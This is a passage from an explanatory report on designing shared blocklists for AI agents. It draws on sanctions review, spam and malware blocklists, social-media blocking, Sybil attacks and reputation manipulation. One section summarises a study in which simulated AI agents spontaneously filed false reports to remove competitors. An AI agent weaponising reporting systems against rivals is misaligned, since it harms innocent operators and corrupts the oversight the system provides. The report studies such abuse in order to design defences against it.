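In the first ruling, the court nevertheless accepted some secrecy. The EU could freeze Kadi's money without warning him, because a warning would have let him move it, but it had to give reasons afterwards.

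Partly in response to such cases, the Security Council created an Ombudsperson in 2009 to review requests for removal from the al-Qaida list. The Ombudsperson spends about four months gathering information from governments and another two in dialogue with the listed person, with extensions possible, and then recommends whether to keep the listing based on whether it has a reasonable and credible basis today. Since 2011, a recommendation to delist has taken effect after 60 days unless every member of the sanctions committee votes to keep the listing, or one refers the matter to the full Security Council. A single government therefore can't block a removal in committee.

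By the early 2020s the office had completed more than 80 cases, and roughly seven in ten had ended in delisting, including Kadi's in 2012. That share is about twice that of DHS TRIP, but the comparison is loose because the UN's petitioners knew they were listed and had often been listed for many years. The Ombudsperson also need not find that the original listing was wrong to recommend removing someone who has since changed. The procedure depends heavily on one official, and the post was empty for nearly a year after the second Ombudsperson left in 2017.

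### Which reasons for secrecy apply to agents

The government has serious reasons for secrecy. According to GAO, officials fear that telling suspects they are listed could expose an informant or a surveillance method, and could lead the suspects to change their behaviour or destroy evidence. Officials must also refuse to answer people who aren't listed, because if they told all of those people they were clear, a refusal would confirm that someone was on the list.

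Some of this applies to agents. A fraudster who learns exactly which click pattern exposed an agent can change the pattern. If investigators are tracing an unsigned agent by planting canaries, an early warning would let its operator stop the agent before the trace is complete. A short delay in giving notice makes sense in that case, as it did for freezing Kadi's assets. A list keeper may also need to protect a reporter that fears retaliation.

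Most of the case for keeping government watchlists secret doesn't apply to agent blocklists. A suspect may not know he is under surveillance, but an operator whose agent has been refused by 20 sites in an afternoon already knows that something is wrong. A determined offender could also test for a listing by sending the agent to a few sites that subscribe to the list. Hiding the listing would therefore mainly keep honest operators from finding out what to fix.

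A list keeper can also describe the conduct without revealing how anyone detected it. In the booking agent's case, the ticket site could disclose the seat holds and when they began. The travel firm already has both in its own logs, so this would reveal no secret, but the firm would learn what it has to explain.

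## What do spam, malware and social-media blocklists show about copied listings?

Email providers, security firms and social-media users have shared blocklists for years. These lists resemble a blocklist of agents more than credit files or watchlists do, because strangers choose to use them and software acts on the entries within seconds. Some correct mistakes within days, while others have spread mistakes to copies the original list keeper doesn't control.

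### How a mail server checks a blocklist

Most email blocklists contain network addresses, the numbers that identify connections to the internet. A mail server usually checks them through the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory for turning names into addresses:

1. Another computer connects to deliver a message. The mail server notes its network address, say 192.0.2.7.
2. The server reverses the four numbers to get 7.2.0.192, adds the blocklist's domain name and looks up the result as if it were a website.
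3. If the address isn't on the list, the answer is that no such name exists. If it is, the answer is a code such as 127.0.0.2, in which the last number gives the type of listing.
4. The server follows whatever rule its owner has set for that code. It might reject the message, send it to the spam folder or count the listing as one sign of spam among several.

Corrections take effect quickly under this design. Mail servers reuse an old answer only for a short time, often minutes, before looking the address up again. They therefore soon stop acting on an entry that the list keeper has deleted, even if their owners never hear about the mistake. A server that rejects a message also usually returns an error naming the blocklist, so the sender knows whom to contact.

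### How addresses get off the list

Spamhaus, a nonprofit founded in 1998, runs some of the most widely used email blocklists. It keeps different kinds of listing apart and has a different way out of each:

| List | What it contains | How an entry usually ends |
|---|---|---|
| Spamhaus Blocklist | Addresses that researchers have linked to spammers or their suppliers | The internet provider deals with the problem and asks for removal |
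| Exploits Blocklist | Infected or hijacked computers, which Spamhaus detects automatically | It expires after the bad traffic stops, or the address's user requests removal online |
| Policy Blocklist | Address ranges, mostly home connections, that shouldn't send mail directly to other mail servers | Someone running a legitimate mail server there requests an exemption |

Automatic expiry works for spam because list keepers still get new evidence about listed senders. They run spamtraps, which are email addresses that no person uses, so any mail sent there is probably unwanted. The traps still accept mail from listed senders, so a list keeper can tell that the spam has stopped even if every subscriber is refusing the sender's mail. For AI agents, a list keeper could run a decoy shop that still admits listed agents, giving them the same chance to show that they have improved.

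Spamhaus doesn't charge for removal, but some other list keepers have. SORBS, which closed in 2024, once asked listed senders for a $50 donation. UCEPROTECT sells faster removal, although its entries for single addresses expire for free after seven days without new spam. Charging for removal gives a list keeper a reason to list more people, and a spammer can afford the fee as easily as an innocent business. RFC 6471, guidance from the Internet Research Task Force, says blocklists must not charge for removal.

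Some list keepers also deliberately list the innocent. SPEWS, an anonymous blocklist of the early 2000s, widened a listing to neighbouring addresses if an internet provider kept a spammer as a customer. UCEPROTECT's broadest list can cover a provider's whole network. List keepers do this because they expect a provider that ignores spam complaints to pay attention when its other customers threaten to leave. But those customers can't remove the spammer themselves. The equivalent for agents would be to refuse everyone who uses a hosted browser platform until the platform expelled one fraudster.

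### Who else uses a blocked address

Even a correct listing can affect innocent people. A mobile company or household router may put many users behind one address. Providers also reassign addresses, so a new customer may receive one that a spammer used the day before.

Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse*, looked for shared and reassigned addresses in 151 public blocklists over 83 days. They identified shared addresses by searching the file-sharing network BitTorrent for addresses from which several users answered at once. They identified reassigned addresses by using logs from volunteer-hosted measurement devices to find areas of the internet where a device's address changed about once a day.

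The study identified 29,700 of the 2.2 million listed addresses as shared and 22,700 as frequently reassigned, or about 1% each. The true shares are probably higher, because the researchers could detect sharing only among BitTorrent users and the measurement devices cover a small part of the internet. About 60% of the lists contained at least one shared address.

Most of the shared addresses had only two detectable users, but one had 78, and many more people who weren't using BitTorrent could have been behind it. The study didn't observe anyone being refused, so these are people a block could have affected.

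| Type of listed address | Removed within two days | Average time on a list |
|---|---|---|
| Frequently reassigned | 77.5% | 3 days |
| Shared | 60% | 10 days |
| All listed addresses | 42% | 9 days |

Three days is short compared with the years that some watchlist errors have lasted. But if an address changes hands daily, even a two-day listing can block someone who had nothing to do with the spam. Some entries also lasted for the entire 44-day second observation period.

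More recent figures suggest that address sharing now affects much of internet use. *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses* (2026) found that over 40% of traffic came from less than 2% of active addresses. Large mobile and home internet providers may put hundreds or thousands of users behind one address. The problem is much smaller under IPv6, the newer system with far more addresses, though some mobile providers are exceptions. The study also found massively shared addresses at proxy services in cloud data centres. Agents often run in such data centres, so a listing that identified an agent only by its network address could block many unrelated customers.

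Ramanathan and colleagues describe a user who had to prove they were human on every Cloudflare-protected site they tried, because someone else behind the same IP address was sending spam. Cloudflare advised resetting the device or asking the internet provider for a new address, which APNIC's *Reduce the effects of NAT for your IP blocklists* (2020) says may be impossible or too expensive for some users.

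A list keeper can avoid some of this harm by checking how many people use an address before listing it. Among websites, a small share of entries accounts for the worst cases. *The Web is Still Small After More Than a Decade* (2020) found that almost half of the blocklisted addresses it examined hosted a single domain, and fewer than 10% hosted more than 100.

### How reliable are threat feeds?

Security firms and volunteers also publish threat feeds, regularly updated lists of addresses or files linked to attacks. *Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) compared 47 feeds of addresses and 8 of malicious files, mainly between December 2017 and July 2018.

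The address feeds overlapped very little. Among feeds of computers that scan others for weaknesses, 73% of the addresses appeared in only one feed. The figure was 88% for computers that try to guess passwords and over 97% for every other type, including spam and malware. Each feed evidently covers only a small part of the internet, so a subscriber that relies on one will miss most known attackers.

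Li and colleagues' comparison doesn't show that list keepers rarely copy one another, because duplicate feeds and offshoots were removed first. Even among the remaining feeds, 93% of one small feed also appeared in a much larger one, which had published 88% of the shared entries first. The small feed may have copied those entries, or both may have detected the same attackers. One of the study's sources was a paid service that combined more than a hundred others, and such pooling can hide where the original evidence came from.

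Repeated listings can also mislead subscribers. One feed republished all its old entries at the end of every month, so nearly two-thirds of its addresses appeared seven times during the study.

Nobody has a complete record of which addresses are malicious, so the researchers looked for entries that were clearly wrong or unsafe to block. Of the 47 feeds, 33 contained addresses that were unreachable on the public internet when first listed. One spam feed consisted mostly of such addresses, perhaps on purpose, since some lists include idle ranges that spammers control. Twenty-one feeds, including some of those 33, contained addresses of very popular websites. A paid malware feed contained 3,489 addresses belonging to large content delivery networks, which carry traffic for many unrelated sites. These checks catch only glaring mistakes, so the feeds' real error rates could be much higher.

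Feeds also handle old entries differently. Some drop an address after 30 or 90 days, while others list only new sightings and let each subscriber decide how long to keep them. The feeds of malicious files never removed anything. Correct entries don't need to expire, because each is a fingerprint of one exact file, and a malicious file can't later become harmless. But a mistaken entry for a harmless file won't expire either.

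### Ten harmless files

In 2009, a German computer magazine tested how far such a mistake would spread. It created a harmless file, asked the Russian antivirus firm Kaspersky Lab to label it malicious, and uploaded it to VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus products and sends firms samples their own products may have missed. Some months later, more than 20 products on VirusTotal flagged the file.

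Kaspersky then ran a larger version, which it described in Securelist's *On the way to better testing*. It created 20 harmless files, added false labels to ten of them and uploaded all 20 over several days. After ten days, other firms were flagging all ten falsely labelled files, with as many as 14 firms involved.

The rival firm ESET disputed how much of this was copying. In WeLiveSecurity's *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010), its researchers noted that several firms had flagged only one or two of the files, and that at least one had called them only "suspicious". Some products may have flagged the files because of features in the files themselves. Kaspersky's account gives no results for the ten files without false labels, which would have helped to show whether this happened.

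At least two products later flagged a simple program built with the same software tools as the test files. ESET also raised the possibility that the false labels had led those products to treat the tools as a sign of malware. If so, the mistake would have spread to software that nobody had reported. A list keeper could make a similar mistake by training a detector on wrong listings of agents.

Another Russian antivirus firm, Dr.Web, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that it had sent two slightly modified but harmless files to a testing laboratory and explained that they were clean. Seven products flagged them immediately, and within a week half of all products did. Dr.Web had never flagged the files itself, so the first detections in this test were genuine errors.

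Kaspersky blamed the copying on product reviews. Reviewers tested products on hundreds of thousands of files, far too many to check by hand, and often treated a file as malicious because other products flagged it. An antivirus firm that correctly cleared a harmless file could get a worse score than one that copied the mistake. ESET thought the more basic problem was that people weren't validating the files. In a later joint post, Securelist's *Cascading false positives*, researchers from the two firms agreed that such errors spread from firm to firm and that reviewers should use smaller sets of properly checked files.

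In August 2015 Reuters reported a much more serious allegation from two anonymous former Kaspersky employees, who said the company had spent more than ten years tricking rivals into flagging harmless files. In one technique they described, engineers added malicious code to a copy of a common program and sent it anonymously to VirusTotal. Rivals' products would then flag the altered copy and might also flag the original.

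Kaspersky Lab (2015) called the accusations false and said it had itself been a victim of such an attack in 2012. But someone was planting altered files. In March 2013 Microsoft's antivirus program quarantined legitimate printer software because it resembled a doctored copy, and the company's researchers eventually found thousands of files altered the same way. Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer case, and nobody has publicly established who was responsible.

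Security executives told Reuters that by 2015 false alarms had become much less of a problem, partly because firms had stopped accepting rivals' verdicts without checking. An antivirus firm can check a verdict because it has the file, but a hotel site that finds the booking agent on a blocklist can't examine the seat holds unless the listing includes a record of them.

### Twitter users who blocked strangers in bulk

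Social-media lists raise a further difficulty because people disagree about what counts as misconduct. Jhaver, Ghoshal and colleagues studied lists that Twitter users shared to protect themselves from harassment (*Online Harassment and Content Moderation*, 2018). They interviewed 14 subscribers and 14 people whom a list had blocked.

The study focused on Good Game Auto Blocker, a blocklist aimed at supporters of GamerGate, an online movement that many people associated with harassment. At least in its early days, software added anyone who followed more than two of a few prominent GamerGate accounts to the blocklist. This caught the fast-food chain KFC, whose account followed back its followers. The blocklist had a set of exceptions for mistakes like this, and people could appeal.

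One woman said the list's moderators had refused to remove her because she had shared posts by people they objected to, which she called guilt by association. The interviews can't show how often the list was wrong, because the researchers recruited listed users who were prominent in GamerGate discussions and didn't check whether their interviewees had harassed anyone.

Another list, Block Bot, required two moderators to agree before it blocked an account, and any moderator could undo a block. Interviewees complained about mistakes on Good Game Auto Blocker but not on Block Bot. This is weak evidence for human review, because all the listed users in the study came from Good Game Auto Blocker.

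Jhaver and colleagues call the spread of errors through copied lists "blocking contagion". When people copied a popular list to start their own, they also copied its mistakes. A wrongly listed person might then have to appeal to several list keepers, some of whom they had never heard of.

Subscribers had good reasons to accept some errors. One had received hundreds of hostile tweets an hour, and another said that without Block Bot, many transgender people would have left Twitter. When subscribers noticed that a list had blocked somebody they liked, they unblocked that person by hand, but none of them seemed troubled by mistakes they might have missed.

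### Mastodon, where one block can cut off a community

Mastodon is a social network made up of thousands of independently run servers. A moderator can block an entire server, which cuts off all its users, including those who have done nothing wrong. Many moderators start from shared lists, and some tools copy updates from these lists automatically.

Few Mastodon servers publicly explain their blocks. Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media*, examined 1,807 servers with at least ten active users. Only 364 published their blocklists, and 169 of those (about 9% of all the servers) gave reasons. Larger servers were more open, but fewer than half of those with 1,000 or more users published a list.

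Some shared lists require several servers to agree. Seirdy Tier-0 includes a server only if it appears on at least 15 of 27 source lists, although its keeper can make exceptions. CARIAD requires 51% agreement among its sources, followed by a manual review. These rules should prevent one moderator's grudge from being enough to get a server listed. But Seirdy Tier-0 doesn't name its 27 sources, so an outsider can't tell how many sources' moderators judged the server themselves and how many copied the block from elsewhere.

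Zhang and colleagues also interviewed 12 people, nearly all of them moderators. Several were wary of over-blocking, which can isolate new servers that are still learning to moderate and make it harder for people from under-represented groups to reach others. One moderator said they blocked a server when its administrators ignored complaints or were themselves the problem. This is a fairer reason to block a whole server than one user's bad behaviour, because the administrators had a chance to act.

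Size also protected some servers. Two interviewees wanted to block large servers such as mastodon.social for poor moderation, but that would have cut their own users off from a huge number of people. Sites may be similarly reluctant to refuse a large AI company's agent.

### Why subscribers rarely check

Many subscribers know that their lists contain errors. Ramanathan and colleagues surveyed 65 network operators, and 59% said they used blocklists to block traffic directly. Of the 34 who answered questions about accuracy, 76% thought reassigned addresses made the lists less accurate, and 56% thought the same of addresses that carriers share among customers. But an operator that blocks a connection doesn't see what the visitor would have done, so a wrongful block looks the same in its logs as a justified one.

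Checking also takes time that security staff don't have. *A different cup of TI?* (2020) reports interviews with 14 professionals who used paid threat feeds. They mostly judged the feeds informally and cared more about saving their analysts' time than about how many threats a feed caught.

A subscriber can get some idea of the damage a new list would do by first checking it against past traffic. *Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?* (2025) compared free threat lists with a week of real users' DNS lookups to see which lookups the lists would have blocked. A shop could likewise check a list of misbehaving agents against the agents that have already bought from it and paid without trouble.

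Without such checks, subscribers may forget that they are using a list. The Open Relay Database, an email blocklist, closed in December 2006, but some mail servers kept querying it. In March 2008 it began reporting every address as listed, and those servers started rejecting all incoming mail.

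## Can offenders escape a list, and can rivals abuse it?

Most wrong entries on older lists came from accidents or carelessness. A shared blocklist of AI agents would also attract people who try to defeat it. An offender can drop its listed name and return under a new one, which is called whitewashing. A rival can get an honest competitor listed by filing a false report.

It is hard to stop offenders from escaping a list while also stopping rivals from abusing it. If operators can't change their names, neither offenders nor operators who were falsely reported can escape a listing. If list keepers demand more from those who file reports, fewer false reports get through, but some real victims of misbehaving agents won't report them.

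### Why free names make newcomers suspect

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, used a simple game to work out how much whitewashing harms everyone else. In each round, players pair off at random. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. If one cheats and the other cooperates, the cheat gets 2 points and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything. Some players leave after every round and newcomers replace them. Anyone can look up what a name has done before.

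Players can safely trust newcomers if everyone must keep the same name, because anyone who cheats gets cheated in the next round. Cheating then brings no net gain as long as at least half the players stay on after each round. But a player who can change names can cheat, gain the extra point and return as a newcomer whom everybody trusts.

Players can prevent whitewashing if established players cheat all newcomers, and newcomers accept this until they have a record of their own. Friedman and Resnick call this paying dues. A player who whitewashes now gains 1 point but loses 2 in the next round, because an established partner treats them as a newcomer and leaves them with −1 instead of 1. Unfortunately, honest newcomers are cheated too. Whenever one meets an established player, the two get 1 point between them instead of 2.

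Friedman and Resnick proved that with even a small share of malicious players or honest mistakes, no stable set of strategies does much better than distrusting every newcomer. Distrusting newcomers only after an established player has just cheated would not help much in a large group, because somebody has nearly always just cheated or made a mistake.

If an operator can get a new signing key for free, a site learns very little from an agent's absence from a blocklist. The site will have to restrict every agent it doesn't know, perhaps by letting each one hold two seats instead of ten. So when keys are free, a blocklist works only alongside something close to an allowlist.

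One remedy is to charge a fee for each new name. If the fee is high enough, sites can trust newcomers from the start, because replacing a name is expensive. A fee is less wasteful than a long registration process, since somebody receives the money. But it keeps out people who can't afford it and people who only want to try the service.

The other remedy is a name that nobody can replace. A certificate provider only ever issues each person one name for a particular setting, such as a group of support forums. Standard encryption can keep that name from revealing who the person is. Players in the game would choose such a name if they could, because others would then trust them immediately.

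Once-only names are harder to arrange for companies, because the owner of a banned firm can register another one. They also make false flags worse, because an innocent operator can't start again under a new name and depends entirely on the list keeper to correct the mistake.

### When does cheating pay?

A good reputation gives an operator future income to lose, but it also brings in more money to steal. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an agent that can cheat once, abandon its name and start again. In the simplest case, reputations change very slowly and a cheat who restarts behaves honestly from then on. Cheating then pays if

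θV − K + βfV₀/(1 − β) > fV/(1 − β)

The agent handles business worth V in each period. It earns a share f of that as a fee and could steal a share θ. Starting again costs K, and a newcomer gets business worth V₀. β is the value of next period's income relative to this period's. The left side is the theft, minus the cost of restarting, plus a newcomer's honest income. The right side is the honest income from keeping the old name.

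Suppose a booking agent handles $100,000 a month, earns a 6% fee and could steal 70%. Restarting costs $5,000, a newcomer gets $1,000 of business a month, and β is 0.9. The proportions come from the paper's numerical examples, but the dollar amounts are invented.

- If the agent stays honest, it earns $6,000 a month, which is worth $60,000 in total after discounting.
- If it cheats, it steals $70,000, spends $5,000 on restarting and then earns a newcomer's fees worth $540. The total is $65,540.

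Cheating is more profitable than honesty in this case. If the agent handled only $20,000 a month, honesty would be worth $12,000 and cheating $9,540, so it would stay honest. The break-even point is about $44,600 a month. The agent therefore becomes dangerous only after it has built up a good record, when a list of past offenders would have no entry for it.

The result depends heavily on patience. If β were 0.95, honesty would be worth $120,000 to the larger agent and cheating only about $66,000. But an operator about to close down has much less to lose by cheating. These figures also depend on a cheat remaining a small newcomer. Cheating would be more attractive if the cheat could rebuild its business within months.

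A deposit can make honesty worth more than cheating. Suppose the operator must lock up $10,000, which it forfeits if it cheats, and tying up the money costs 3% a month. Cheating is now worth about $55,500 and honesty $57,000. But honest operators also bear the cost of the deposit, and Gatta and colleagues find that larger deposits reduce the effort honest agents put into good service. They recommend the smallest deposit that still prevents cheating.

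### One rival with many names

Someone who can create identities easily can also use many of them at once. Douceur named this problem in *The Sybil Attack* (2002). On a shared blocklist, a rival could register several sites as reporters and have them all accuse the same competitor. Requiring two reports before blocking an agent works well against independent mistakes, but gives no protection if one person controls both reporters. An offender can also have its own identities praise one another until its record looks excellent.

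Without an authority that checks identities, the obvious defences against fake reporters are weak. A list keeper could make every new reporter solve a computing puzzle, to limit how many names one attacker can create. But an attacker with 1,000 times the computing power of the weakest honest reporter can still pass as 1,000 reporters. If the puzzles are set at different times, the attacker can reuse the same computers to create as many names as it likes.

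Asking existing members to vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem either. If a newcomer needs five members to vouch for it, five fake members can vouch for any number of others. And if members test newcomers at different times, even an attacker with very little computing power can get several names accepted. With 100 honest members, it could approach them in groups of five, using a different name for each group, and have 20 accepted.

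Douceur concludes that large systems need some authority, explicit or implicit, to tie each party to one identity. But *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offers no way to ensure that each party gets only one identity. In practice, someone has to check by hand or in person, which may be slow and expensive, and the authority must also find and cancel lost or stolen identities.

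### What happened when almost anyone could rate an agent

ERC-8004, the proposed Ethereum standard for recording feedback about agents, is an open reputation system rather than a blocklist, but it faces the same attacks. It went live in January 2026 and also runs on other blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers maintain together. It has three parts:

- The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a digital token. The token points to a file describing what the agent does and how to reach it. Owners can transfer the token, so an agent's name and record can pass to somebody else.
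- The Reputation Registry records feedback as a number with optional labels. Any account can rate an agent unless it belongs to the agent's owner or an authorised operator. Reviewers can withdraw a rating, though it stays visible, and anyone can add a reply.
- The Validation Registry is meant to hold the results of independent checks on an agent's work, such as running a task again to see whether the answer holds up.

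*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that more than 550,000 agent identities had been registered in blockchain markets by October. But many of these identities have no working agent behind them. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined three blockchains up to May 13 and found that only 3% to 15% of registered agents had a valid file listing at least one service. The Validation Registry wasn't yet running on any of the three.

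Their results for the Reputation Registry were worse:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Records with no payment proof or task link | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as possibly coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Agents with at least one rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Agents that keep any feedback without the flagged reviewers | 1,312 (84%) | 954 (22%) | 3,770 (13%) |

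Xiong and colleagues looked for coordinated reviewers by tracing who had first sent money to each reviewer's account. They flagged reviewers whose funds led back to the same source. This is evidence of coordination but not proof, because a company that sets up accounts for many separate customers could leave the same trail. The largest groups also worked their way through many agents, reusing the same scores and labels, which adds to the suspicion.

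Manipulation is also cheap. The median cost of pushing an agent's average rating above 90 out of 100 would be between $0.0027 and $0.055, depending on the blockchain. Ruining a rating costs no more. The registry's built-in summary is a plain average with almost no limit on the size of a rating, so one extreme number can outweigh more than a thousand good reviews.

The flagged feedback sometimes lowered agents' ratings. For agents rated by both flagged and unflagged reviewers, the median change when the researchers removed the flagged ratings was a fall of 11 points on Ethereum but a rise of 9 on BNB Smart Chain. The study doesn't show whether anyone meant to harm those agents, or whether the ratings lost them any business.

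Xiong and colleagues recommend using the median rating instead of the average, capping the influence of reviewers who share a source of funds, and tying each rating to a payment or a confirmed task. The first two would suit a blocklist, but proof of payment would not, because the booking agent's offence was holding 340 seats without paying for any. A better requirement for such reports is proof that the agent visited the site, such as its signed requests.

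### When agents use reports as a weapon

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), Ye and Steinhardt tested what agents do when they can report one another. They simulated three kinds of competition, in which agents marketed products on social media, ran rival chatbots or fished the same lake. Half the agents in each simulation were good and half were bad. Some bad agents ran on a model trained on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations. Others had instructions to win at all costs, sometimes with a suggestion or an order to abuse the reporting system.

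Under the simplest rule, any report removed the accused agent at once. The agents trained on bad advice and code began filing false reports against competitors without being told to. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, good agents were removed nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishing simulation, the same kind of agents filed mostly accurate reports, probably because removing an agent that overfished left more fish for the rest.

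Ye and Steinhardt then had a small language model check each report before removing anyone. This helped, but a false reporter could try again in the next round. They also tried removing every reporter whose accusation failed the check. That punished honest mistakes as harshly as deliberate abuse, and in one chatbot test it did worse than removing agents at random.

Their better designs score each reporter's reliability:

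R = (2 + v)/(3 + v + f)

Here v and f are the numbers of the reporter's accusations that passed and failed the check. A new reporter's R is 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's R to a suspicion total for the accused, and the checker investigates once that total reaches 2/3. It then updates R for everyone who contributed and resets the total to zero. A new reporter can trigger a check alone, but one false report lowers its R to 1/2, and it then needs other reporters to help reach the threshold.

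Because true and false reports count equally, a reporter can keep making false accusations if it also reports obvious offenders. If half its reports are false, its score settles at about 0.5 and two reports will always trigger a check. Counting each false report three times lowers the score to 0.25, but it still doesn't fall any further.

Escalating penalties remove this floor. The first false report counts three times, the second six times, the third nine times and so on, so the formula becomes

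R = (2 + v)/(3 + v + 3(1 + 2 + … + f))

The table shows what happens to a reporter that is wrong half the time:

| Reports so far | Equal weights | Each false report counts triple | Escalating penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 true, 1 false | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 10 true, 10 false | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| 100 true, 100 false | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

Ye and Steinhardt compared the designs in 12 combinations of simulation and bad agent. They scored each design on how well it removed bad agents while sparing good ones, where 1 is no better than chance. In the chatbot simulation with the trained bad agents, escalating penalties scored 2.39, checking every report 1.89, equal weights 1.41 and removing everyone who was reported 1.10. Escalating penalties beat equal weights in 10 of the 12 combinations and ranked first or second among all the designs in 11.

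Escalating penalties did worse than removing failed reporters outright when the chatbot agents had explicit orders to abuse the reporting system, scoring 1.83 against 6.83. Outright removal works well if nearly every false report is malicious. A list keeper won't know that in advance, so escalating penalties are the safer choice because they rarely do badly.

The simulations lasted only 15 rounds, too few to reveal a flaw in the escalating formula. A large site whose reports are right 99% of the time would have a score of 0.86 after 1,000 reports but only 0.40 after 10,000, even with no change in accuracy. A permanent list would have to let old mistakes expire, or its most experienced reporters would eventually lose their influence.

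The simulated reporters also couldn't come back under new names. On a real list with free registration, a reporter with a low score could sign up again and start over at 2/3. Whitewashing is a problem among reporters too, but distrusting all new reporters would make it harder for a small site to report a real attack.

### What the cures cost honest newcomers

If new names are free, a deposit of 10% of an operator's monthly business, the rate used earlier, is too small to deter newcomers from stealing. A newcomer with $1,000 of business a month would lock up only $100, so it could steal $700, lose the deposit and start again under a new name every month. In the model, the deposit would have to be about $660 to deter this. Locking up that much, at 3% a month, would cost an honest newcomer about $20 of its $60 in monthly fees. A flat entry fee of $5,000 would be far worse, since a newcomer that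 never grew would earn fees worth only $600 in total.

Deposits work even when nobody can find an agent's owner. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) compares ownerless agents to ships, which a court can seize when the shipowner is out of reach. But if a listing automatically forfeits the deposit, the victim of a false report loses money as well as access. The list keeper also has a reason to add more listings if it keeps the money. Taking a deposit should therefore require a stronger finding than blocking an agent does.

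Zhang, Luo and Kate propose limiting how much a newcomer can take. In their payment system, a new seller pays a non-refundable fee and can then accept purchases up to that amount at a time, so a $50 fee supports $50 of purchases. Satisfied customers raise the limit. Extra fake names don't help a cheat, because each needs its own fee. In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, the system held losses within the set limit. It also makes malicious complaints expensive, because a buyer must spend money with honest sellers before its bad reviews can do much damage. But somebody has to choose the starting group of trusted members on which the system relies.

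Operator verification is almost no burden for a large AI company. The six-person travel firm could probably manage it too, but a student testing a first agent may have no company to verify. Even light requirements can put people off. Hill and Shaw's *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts* found that when online communities began to require accounts, the rule deterred good contributions as well as bad ones. Sites can limit the harm by asking for verification only before risky actions, so an unknown agent can still compare prices or hold a couple of seats.

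Penalties for false reports hurt small sites that rarely report anyone the most, because a site that has filed only two reports can lose most of its influence through one honest mistake. The fairest compromise is to let a new reporter trigger an investigation but not a block, and to limit how many investigations it can have open at once. A false report then wastes some of the list keeper's time, but the accused doesn't lose any customers. The list keeper should also penalise reporters only when they get the facts wrong. The ticket site described the 340 unpaid holds accurately, so it should keep its standing even if the travel firm clears its name.

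## How much evidence should a listing need, and how long should it last?

A list keeper that can tell honest reporters from dishonest ones still has to decide how sure to be before it publishes a listing. How sure it should be depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The harm figures in this section are invented and in arbitrary units.

### The threshold for one site

Let p be the chance that an agent will misbehave if a site lets it in. Let A be the harm from admitting an offender and B the loss from blocking an innocent agent. Admitting the agent costs p × A on average, and blocking it costs (1 − p) × B. Blocking is cheaper when

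p > B / (A + B)

If a lost sale costs a shop 1 and a fraud costs it 9, the shop should block any agent with more than a 10% chance of misbehaving. A bank that also loses 1 on a lost sale but 99 on a fraud should block any agent with more than a 1% chance.

A block can't undo past harm, so p has to describe future conduct. The ticket site is certain that the booking agent held 340 seats. But now that the travel firm allows only four holds per client, the agent is much less likely to do it again.

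The shop's calculation also leaves out the operator's loss. If the travel firm loses another 1 from a wrongful block, a threshold fair to both sides would be 2/11, or 18%.

### Why a shared list needs more evidence

Suppose 20 such shops subscribe to one list, and an offender would have cheated all of them. Listing it prevents 180 of harm. If listing an innocent agent did 20 times the damage of one wrongful block, that damage would be 20, and the threshold would still be 20/(20 + 180), or 10%.

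Being excluded everywhere probably does more harm than that, because the agent can't go to another shop and the operator may lose its clients. If that harm is 400, the threshold rises to 400/580, or 69%.

In the earlier example where 0.5% of agents were offenders, one flag from a good detector meant a 32% chance of guilt, and a second independent flag raised it to 98%. If past guilt is a fair guide to future conduct, one flag would justify a shop's own block, but a shared listing would need two independent flags.

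The 69% threshold is too high if innocent parties have an easy way around the list. If users can simply finish their purchases by hand, the harm from exclusion may be no more than 20, and the list needs no more evidence than a single shop does. The estimate of the harm a listing prevents could also be too high. If shops would have caught the offender after it cheated five of them, the listing prevents a harm of only 45, and the threshold rises to 90%. A list keeper should therefore set a separate threshold for each kind of misconduct.

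Weaker reports also need careful handling. If the blocklist sent all 20 shops a report about an agent with a 32% chance of misbehaving, each shop would apply its own 10% threshold and refuse the agent. On average, those refusals would prevent about 58 of harm at a cost of about 271, even though every shop had made the right choice for itself.

A planned Cloudflare score could have this effect. Rijo (2026) reports in *Cloudflare Verified bots face trust scores for ignoring site rules* that the company will use its continuing checks on recognised bots to give each one a "trust band". The band will reflect repeated behaviour instead of single events and will come with the observations behind it. Customers will eventually choose how low a bot can fall before they treat it differently, though as of October Cloudflare had set no date for this. Letting customers choose suits sites with different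 risks, but if most chose similar cut-offs, they would create a shared block without anyone deciding to.

### Responses short of a ban

Suppose a rate limit at all 20 shops would prevent half the harm, or 90, and cost an innocent operator only 10. The rate limit would be worth imposing if the chance of misconduct were at least 10%. A full listing would prevent another 90 of harm but cost an innocent operator another 390, so it would require a chance of at least 81%, compared with 69% if a rate limit weren't an option.

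A list could use five levels of response:

| Response | What it would mean for the booking agent | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | The list keeper contacts the travel firm and tells no subscribers | One plausible report |
| Rate limit | The agent can hold only a few seats at a time | One report with a record of the conduct, such as signed requests |
| Extra checks | The client must confirm each booking | The same, plus signs that the agent went beyond its user's wishes |
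| Temporary hold | Sites refuse the agent for two days | One credible report of serious harm still in progress |
| Full listing | Sites refuse the agent until the listing expires | Independent evidence that further harm is very likely |

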